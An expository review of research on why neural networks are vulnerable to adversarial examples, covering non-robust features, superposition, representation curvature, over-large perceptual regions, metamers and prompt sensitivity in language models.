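*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that helps predict the label. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears or a tail do, the classifier will use the texture too.

To make this precise, they define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

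average of y f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image:

average of [the smallest value of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0. Suppose the linear model above is a feature whose average correlation with the label is 0.5. An attacker can lower y f(x) by 0.96 for every image, which brings the average to −0.46, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average.

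Ilyas and colleagues also studied a mathematical model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. An example with two coordinates shows why the best classifier would rely on a fragile feature. The first coordinate, x₁, averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Although x₂ is tiny, it is more reliable than x₁ because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The best possible classifier checks the sign of x₁ + 200x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses only x₁. For a typical member of the positive class, the sum is 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering x₂ by 0.04 changes the sum to −3, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

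A change of 0.04 is small in absolute terms, but it is four standard deviations of the second input. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability in their model to this mismatch between the distance used to limit the attacker and distance measured relative to the spread of the data. Two inputs that look alike can therefore be far apart even before the network transforms them, because people and the classifier measure distance differently.

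Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as frog.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "frog". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
3. Label the changed picture "frog" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on this set, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

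To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random, so the visible content carried almost no information about the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a frog. Under that rule, a learner that relied on visible content would call every dog in the test a frog and get nearly everything wrong. The researchers used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of the larger ImageNet dataset.

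| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers could do better only if the tiny changes contained patterns that also occur in photos of real frogs.

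In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image until its representation in the network's second-to-last layer nearly matched that of an unrelated image. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting image. When they did the same with a network trained to resist attacks, the resulting images kept mostly the features that the robust network used, and ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with some resistance to attacks.

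The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs probably rely on similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. They found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues acknowledge some limits to their result. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information about the new class leaks into the random version of the dataset, which may account for a small part of the 63.3% accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the 43.7% accuracy on the other version, because the visible content there points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier can learn nothing useful, so at least some attacks work in another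 way.

### Are these features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that predicting labels is not enough to make a feature real. If someone stamped a meaningless mark on every training picture of a frog, a classifier would learn to use the mark, even though it does not describe frogs. They argue that a real feature should be useful whatever task a network trains on.

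Li and colleagues therefore built one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One way used labels, and the other three trained the network without labels to match altered copies of the same photograph, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear probe on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained the same way on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when training used labels but only 0.141 for noise removal, compared with 0.861 for robust features under noise removal.

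Adversarial examples showed the same pattern. They transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the designs were the same.

These results show that non-robust features are poor general descriptions of an image, but not that they are absent from real photographs. The comparison with a stamped mark fails here because the test photographs in the relabelling experiment were unaltered, and a classifier that had learned only an artificial mark would have found nothing in them to use. The other training methods may miss these patterns because a network that fills in patches or removes noise reduces its training error mostly by reproducing large differences in brightness and colour. A faint pattern may reduce that error too little for the network to learn it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

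*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply, but it addresses a different gap in the theory. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues start from counterexamples like Nakkiran's and divide attacks into those that change predictive features of the data and those that exploit a blind spot of one particular network, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If the attack changes the copies' answers about as much as they would differ between ordinary images from the two classes, it has probably changed features that all the networks use, whereas an attack that barely changes their answers is a bug.

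Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to both kinds of attacked image. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Examples built not to fool the other copies went back to the original label about 86% of the time. Attacks that made very small changes to the image produced a sizable share of bugs, while attacks that made larger changes mostly worked through features. Crawford and colleagues say that many attacks probably fall between the two kinds. Their method assumes that copies of a network trained from different starting points use the same features.

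They also repeated the experiment with filtered images and got a much weaker result than the theory might suggest. With changes of up to 8/255, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified 61.6% of attacked images, but a network trained normally on the filtered images managed only 2.0%. They found that the filtered images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the data are not the only source of the weakness.

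All these experiments use deliberately altered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can also mislead a classifier on unaltered photographs.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data. Two later papers instead trace it to how a network stores its features. Both start from the common assumption that each feature has its own direction and that a representation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

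The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Give them the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120° apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. To read off the strength of a feature, the network takes the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's true strength plus interference from the others:

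reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i ≠ j

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which gives exactly the right answer. If features 2 and 3 are both present with strength 1, the readings are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so features 2 and 3 are each read at half their true strength. Storing three features in two dimensions therefore works well as long as they rarely occur together.

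With hundreds of features the overlaps are smaller, but there are many more of them. Suppose one feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network ignores readings below 0.2. If one of the 50 is fully present, the network ignores the false reading of 0.1 it causes. But if an attacker raises all 50 by 0.1 each, the false reading is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, well above the threshold. Measured as a Euclidean distance over the 50 strengths, the attacker's change is about 0.71, less than the change of 1 needed to turn one feature fully on. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights. Natural images would almost never produce such a combination, so training rarely penalizes the false reading.

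Superposition is probably common. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from a representation with 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

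To test whether superposition makes a network easier to attack, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used toy models in which superposition can be measured and changed. The models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature is always present, a model can't store more features than it has hidden units without constant interference, but when features are rare, it can store many more. They trained 30 models and attacked each with changes of 10% of the average input's length. In general, the more features a model stored per dimension, the more easily an attack could spoil its reconstruction. One exception was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features in pairs that point in opposite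 directions.

They then reversed the experiment by training the toy models on attacked inputs. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features they stored. The average interference between pairs of features was about twice as high in the non-robust models as in the robust ones. The robust models often resisted attacks better than their lower level of superposition would predict, so which features overlap probably matters as well as how many do.

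The twofold difference comes from the toy models. Nobody can measure interference directly in a full image classifier, because nobody has a list of all its features. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the representations of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately with the same number of directions, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a robust classifier might also discard some of the variety in its images, which could make its representations easier to rebuild even if its features overlap just as much.

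Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last of the four stages of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 features for ordinary images to 351 for images attacked in many small steps. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. A theory in which attacks work by activating many interfering features fits the multi-step result better than the one-step result.

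Stevinson and colleagues made a sharper prediction about the direction of the attack. Their artificial task gives a network several numbers as evidence for each of k classes, and the network has to identify the class with the largest total. It must first compress the evidence into m dimensions, where m is smaller than k, so the class directions overlap. The best attack can then be calculated from the geometry alone. To move the answer from one class to another, each input should change in proportion to the dot product of its direction with the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by a standard search method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions.

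Unlike photographs, the task's inputs all have a known correct answer, even after they are altered. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to switch the network's answer also switched the correct one. The network has no nonlinear layers, so this result qualifies the linear argument. A linear model is vulnerable only if it responds to directions that don't affect the correct answer, and superposition is one thing that can make it do so.

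The arrangement of the features also predicted whether attacks carried over to other networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the evidence was strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

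For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and reduced the number of dimensions in the representation just before the final layer. They calculated how much each attack changed every class's score. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared these side effects with the overlaps between class directions, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the representation had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.

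That drop supports the theory, because attacks should depend less on interference when there is less of it, but it also limits what the theory explains. The network with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, too few for practical use, while the one with ten classified 89.3% correctly. Without a squeezed layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly the training penalised large weights, because a strong penalty also reduces the representation's effective dimensions. Interference between classes therefore accounts for only a small part of the side effects in the networks with the least compression. Interference between features in earlier layers may account for more, but the correlation doesn't measure that.

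Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and they suspect that it matters most in networks short of capacity. Gorton and Lewis think it might be the primary cause but acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes in real models. Both papers differ from Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. On the superposition view, the same pattern in the data could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction.

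### Does the network need to bend at all?

The linear argument and the main toy network of Stevinson and colleagues involve no bending. According to the first explanation, nonlinear layers are what drives similar inputs apart. The Jacobian offers a way to compare these views in a real network, because it gives the movement that a perfectly straight response would produce. Take an image x and a change δ, compute the two representations, and calculate

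r = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x) − J(x) δ‖ / ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖

that is, the error of the linear prediction as a share of the actual movement. For a simple case, let the network compute z² from a single number z, starting at z = 1, where the slope is 2. A step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.21, and the linear prediction is 0.20, so r is about 5%. A step of 1 changes the output by 3, the prediction is 2, and r is 33%. If a representation moves far while r stays close to 0, the network has stretched that direction without bending it, and the second explanation is enough. A large r means that the slope changes along the way.

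Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, ran a close relative of this test on classifiers for ImageNet. They changed each image in 50 equal steps along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, up to a total of 0.05 per pixel value. After each step they recorded the representation in the second-to-last layer and measured the angle between one movement and the next. If the Jacobian predicted every step exactly, all 50 movements would be identical and the angles would be 0. (The reverse isn't true, since steps along a straight line can still differ in length.)

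In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the representations moved along nearly straight lines. In two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the representations of some images did the same, but others turned sharply in the first few steps and then kept a steadier direction. Changes in other directions gave similar results. In the convolutional networks at least, an adversarial change can move the representation to another class almost in a straight line.

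The images with curved surroundings were also harder to attack. Kim and colleagues applied a stronger attack, which takes ten small steps instead of one, and the transformers kept more of their correct answers on these images than on those with straight surroundings. If bending were the main cause of adversarial examples, we would expect them to keep fewer. But the images were less protected than they seemed. After adding a little random noise to an image, Kim and colleagues found a nearly straight path to a wrong answer, and the total change was often smaller than without the noise. The class boundary had been close all along, but the curved surroundings had led the attack in a poor direction.

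A relu network is exactly linear within each region of the input space where the same units are switched on. In the strictest form of the linear argument, an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, which rules out this form, and that the path towards the adversarial version crosses more regions than a path in a random direction does. Counting the borders crossed doesn't show how much the slope changes, so these findings are compatible with the nearly straight paths in ResNet50. A path can cross hundreds of borders and stay almost straight if the slope changes only slightly at each one.

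Kim and colleagues found that activation functions contributed most to the curvature in both ResNet50 and Swin-T. GELU, the smooth activation function in Swin-T, bends the path more than relu does. Attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, add to the effect. A convolution is linear, but attention compares parts of the input by multiplying them, so its scores contain products of input values, much like z² in the example. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses GELU and layer normalisation, behaves like the transformers. A small transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network shows less curvature than the same transformer trained without imitation. These are all small image classifiers by current standards, but the results show that strong local bending depends on the choice of components and training, and that a network can classify photographs well without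 it.

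## Third explanation: models assign too many inputs to each concept

An image classifier with ten object categories is trained only on photographs, but it gives an output for any arrangement of pixels, including pure static. According to the third explanation, the set of inputs it confidently labels "cat" is therefore far larger than the set of pictures a person would call cats, and parts of this larger set lie close to almost any picture. A change too small for a person to notice can then move a photograph of a dog into it.

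The most detailed case for this view comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

PM(c) = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

where D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. (Despite the name, nothing in the definition requires the set to be smooth or to have fewer dimensions than the space around it.) Nobody can list the members of such a set, so they sample it:

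1. Start from noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the pixel values a small step in the direction that most increases the log-probability of class c.
3. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the resulting image.

### How many dimensions the region has

Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of the sampled region in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly a cloud of points spreads over different directions. If λ_j is the variance along the cloud's j-th principal direction,

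PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

A cloud with variance 1 in two directions and none in the rest has a ratio of 4/2 = 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a surface from the distances between nearby samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. The median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The estimate is the d that best fits all the ratios. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and with too few the method underestimates d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their values for networks as lower bounds.

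| Network and pictures | Pixel values | Network's region (PR / neighbours) | Natural images (PR / neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 / at least 500 | about 10 / about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 / at least 412 | 10 / 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 / at least 3,450 | about 20 / about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 / not measured | about 20 / not measured |

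The WideResNet classifies 94.8% of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its region for a text as all images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's embedding. The region for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about as many dimensions as the region for a bedroom, and images sampled from both looked like static.

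The gibberish result suggests that the number has little to do with concepts. It may only show that a search starting from static can steer CLIP's image embedding towards almost any target. The cutoff of 0.6 is also a problem because it excludes typical photographs of what the prompt describes. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description of what they show, while noise scores about 0.25.

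### Why a region with more dimensions lies closer

The distance from a point in a room to a lamp depends on all three of the point's coordinates. The distance to a straight wire that runs the length of the room depends on only two, because some part of the wire is always at the same position along the room as the point. The distance to the floor depends only on the point's height. Each direction in which an object extends far enough removes one coordinate from the distance.

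The same calculation applies to images. The squared difference between two pixel values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. A CIFAR-sized image has D = 3,072 such values, so the squared distance between two random images averages 3,072/6 = 512. If a region extends freely in d directions, its nearest point to an image matches the image in all of them, and only the other D − d directions contribute to the distance.

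Real regions end somewhere, so Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a solid ellipsoid with a random centre:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The second term accounts for images that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge even in the directions it covers. In the simulation, the half-axes range from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509, and the second is 0 because √(20/6) ≈ 1.8 is well below R. A 20-dimensional region is therefore almost as far away as a random point.

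As d rises to 3,072, the simulated squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. At d = 3,072, the formula gives only (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball and so ignores the short half-axes. The calculated squared distance to the ellipsoid itself is about 52, which agrees with the simulation.

Even a squared distance of 50 is too far for an ordinary attack, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The result depends on the region's size as much as on its dimension. If all the half-axes had length 1, the full-dimensional ellipsoid would be a ball at a squared distance of about (22.6 − 1)² ≈ 467, hardly closer than the 20-dimensional one.

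A dimension of 3,060 also doesn't mean that the cat region fills nearly all of image space, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues write. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the ten regions can't overlap, and on average each holds at most a tenth of the volume of that space.

Even a class that contains only a tenth of all noise images can be very close to a typical one. Suppose a network assigned an image to a class whenever its pixel values added up to more than a cutoff, set so that one noise image in ten exceeded it. The sum of 3,072 random values has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 16, so the cutoff is about 1,556.5. A typical noise image falls short by 20.5. Raising every value by 0.007, less than 2/255, makes up the difference because the small changes add up across all the values, as in the linear argument.

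Older geometric accounts attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the data or the input space. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple artificial dataset on which a classifier's error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, an attacker can leave the surface in many directions. Salvatore and colleagues object that the input dimension is fixed, while training can change the region of inputs a model assigns to a concept. Fragile and robust networks for CIFAR-10 both take 3,072 input values, so the input dimension alone can't explain why they differ.

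### The test on 18 networks

If the theory is right, networks that resist attacks better should have regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie further from a random starting point. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. The average dimension of a network's regions fell as its accuracy under attack rose, although nobody had trained these networks to have smaller regions. The squared distance from a random starting point to the region was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. A smaller set of ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

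The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. Most samples from their regions also looked like noise, but a network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable.

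### Does dimension cause fragility or accompany it?

Strictly speaking, all 18 networks have regions of the same dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image with a confidence of 0.95 can change very slightly in any of the 3,072 directions and stay above 0.9. The networks differ in how evenly their samples spread, which depends on how the researchers collected the samples.

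The measured dimension depends heavily on the starting noise. A million images of pure noise, the number of samples Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the fragile WideResNet's score is about 3,060. The two are probably so close because the search has to change a noise image only slightly before the network classifies it as a cat, so the result is still noise. The two predictions are therefore not independent, since a short distance from noise to the region almost guarantees a high measured dimension.

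The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Standard networks often have a confidence above 95% on test images they classify correctly, while robust networks often have only 60% to 70%. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore includes most real cat photographs in a standard network's cat region but excludes most of them from a robust network's. A better comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of real photographs qualifies.

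The comparison with people has a similar flaw. People still recognise a cat in a photograph when every pixel has faint noise, so the set of images that people accept as cats also has, strictly speaking, the full 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs, which are only a small part of that set. The gap between networks and people is surely real, since people don't mistake static for a cat, but its size is unknown.

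The correlation could arise without dimension being the cause. The usual way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples, which directly pushes the regions of the wrong classes away from the training photographs. That could lower the measured dimension as a side effect. Settling this would require training networks to have regions of lower dimension without showing them any attacks, then checking whether they become harder to fool. The search started from the same kind of noise for every network, so the recognisable horses and deer are some evidence that the result is not just an artefact of sampling.

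Distances from noise seem to predict distances from photographs. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for the truck region starting from natural images of other classes, such as cats and ships, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two were closely correlated across networks.

### Different pictures with the same output

Older research also concludes that models assign too many inputs to each concept, but it doesn't start from noise. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input x* that people assign to a different class from x, although the network produces the same output, or the same representation at some layer, for both. They call the general fault excessive invariance.

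They built such examples with an invertible network, whose final vector contains everything needed to reconstruct the image. The classifier uses only part of that vector, the class scores. Suppose an image has two pixels, the network computes s = x₁ + x₂ and n = x₁ − x₂, and the classifier uses only s. The image (3, 1) has s = 4, and the image (2, 4) has n = −2. Running the network backwards from s = 4 and n = −2 gives the image (1, 3). Its right-hand pixel is larger than its left, as in the second image, but its class score is the same as the first image's.

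With ImageNet photographs, each combined picture looked like the photograph that had supplied the ignored part, but all 1,000 of its class scores were exactly the same as the other photograph's. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 also produced such pictures, with approximately matching scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault to the training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors in training but learned to ignore the digit itself, and it misread 73.8% of the digits when they removed the pixel. For an invertible network the error rate was 57.1%, and a new objective that penalised class information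 in the part of the output not used for classification reduced it to 34.7%. Relying on a few predictive patterns could explain both kinds of failure, since it makes a network easily fooled by changes to those patterns and insensitive to other changes.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that moves step by step from one photograph towards another, always in directions that leave the network's confidence unchanged. Starting from a goose, the search reached an image that looks like a Scottish terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 still confidently labels it "goose". On average, the final images differed from the target photographs by 0.008 per pixel value (root mean square). The image reached from the goose is an adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph and an invariance-based one relative to the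 goose photograph, so the same error can be an example of both faults.

The network's confidence in the first picture's class also stayed high all along the straight line between the two pictures, averaging 0.96. Balasubramanian and colleagues then measured confidence over whole triangles between a photograph and two such final images. The average was 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for one trained to resist attacks. If robust networks always had smaller regions, the second average should have been lower. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, robust training did lower the average, from 0.68 to 0.59. A triangle covers only a tiny part of image space, so the ResNet result doesn't refute the 18-network trend, but it shows that a region can shrink in some places and grow in others.

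### Metamers

All the regions so far consist of inputs that share an output. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked at representations inside the network in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They took the activations that a natural image produces at one stage, then adjusted a noise image until its activations at that stage nearly matched. The adjusted image is called a model metamer of the original, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same. When two images' activations match at one stage, they also match at all later stages, but they may still differ at earlier ones.

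Volunteers then sorted the metamers of ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages well but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, which the networks still recognised as well as the originals. The result was the same for two speech-recognition networks tested with spoken words, and for networks trained without labels. This is more direct evidence about learned similarity than a shared label, because a photograph and an image that looks like static have nearly the same representation.

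Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. The inputs that a network wrongly treats as equivalent therefore seem to be largely specific to that network, and not a result of the photographs that all the networks learned from. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool several networks trained with labels.

Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a 0.73 correlation, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, were about equally robust, but one's metamers were much easier to recognise. These results make it less likely that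 a single property of the region determines how robust a network is, although recognisability is not the same as dimension.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. When they added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, though still fewer than they did for the adversarially trained network. The part of a region that researchers find depends on where and how they search, which is also true of the perceptual manifolds. Static is rare in ordinary use, so a region full of it does little harm unless the region also comes close to real photographs.

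### Does the argument apply to text?

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that it does. They expect that, for any next word, exponentially many nonsensical texts would lead a language model to predict it confidently. They did not test this, and neither measure of dimension applies directly to strings of tokens, but the strings can be counted. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^53 sequences of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 led to a given next word, there would still be 10^23 such sequences, far more than anyone has ever written.

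Researchers have found individual sequences of this kind. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that replaces an ordinary prompt with an unintelligible one that elicits similar behaviour. These prompts also worked on other models, unlike most metamers. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) tested open and commercial models on questions about passages rewritten as apparent gibberish. The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. Such strings may be closer to garbled shorthand than to random noise, since they still convey the passage's content to several models. These examples prove that some gibberish falls into the same region as normal text, but they don't establish how much does.

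Exact metamers may be impossible in text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that different prompts always lead to different hidden states. Even if that is true, two hidden states a millionth apart could produce practically the same output. Prompts with similar outputs can also have quite different representations before the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-generated prompts often took a different path through a model's layers from comparable natural text. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence that two prompts lie close together in a language model's representation space.

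## Do language models bring paraphrases together or push them apart?

Paraphrases are common in ordinary use of language models, unlike gibberish that works like a normal prompt, which researchers have to search for. One would expect a model that represents meaning to give two wordings of the same question nearly the same representation. Two studies tested this and got seemingly opposite results. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports that the distance between prompts with the same meaning grows from layer to layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) reports that paraphrases are dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the middle ones.

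Both can be right, because the two studies measured different quantities at different tokens.

### Distances that grow with depth

Liu and Chu wanted to explain prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's output to change with the wording of a prompt even when the meaning stays the same. They tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They drew 500 questions at random from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into 12 templates. The plainest template gives the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Others begin with "You are a very helpful AI assistant" or end with an instruction to reply A, B, C or D. They also used 500 open-ended instructions from a fifth dataset, Alpaca.

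Llama 3.2 3B pushed apart the hidden states of the same question written in two templates. On questions from the ARC Challenge dataset, the distance between the two states grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

To connect this distance to the model's output, Liu and Chu treat the part of the network above a given layer as a function of h. Let log π(y | h) be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer y, and let g be the gradient of this function at h₀. This gradient is the Jacobian of a function with a single output, so a Taylor expansion around h₀ gives the usual linear approximation:

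log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = g · Δh + remainder

where the remainder is of the order of ‖Δh‖². If Δh is small, the remainder is negligible. Since a cosine is never above 1, the dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖, approximately

If the right-hand side were close to 0, both templates would give the correct answer nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu found that the gradient shrinks with depth, but the distance grows enough that their product rises in all 11 models. They conclude that language models do not cluster prompts with the same meaning and have to learn each wording separately in training.

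Like the Jacobian's bound, this one is only an upper limit. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so a random Δh would change the log-probability by only about 2% of the bound. In one of Liu and Chu's comparisons, using a random digit instead of an answer letter as y raised the bound but lowered the actual difference.

They also compared the bound with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, the share of template pairs for which a model answers the same question correctly with one template and wrongly with the other. Within each family, models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive, but each family has only two or three models, so this is weak support.

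### Typos, formatting changes and synonyms

Liu and Chu also compared three ways of altering a prompt. They put typos in one to three words, made one to three formatting changes, such as a doubled space or a capital letter in the middle of a word, or had GPT-5.4 paraphrase the prompt by replacing one to three words with equivalents. For most combinations of model and dataset, typos moved the representation furthest, followed by formatting changes and then paraphrases.

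They attribute the ranking to the tokenizer. A typo can break a familiar word into several fragments, much as the capital letter in "Anyhow" splits that word in two, whereas replacing a word leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact. But these paraphrases keep the sentence's structure and change at most three words, so the ranking doesn't show that a thorough rewording moves a representation less than a typo does.

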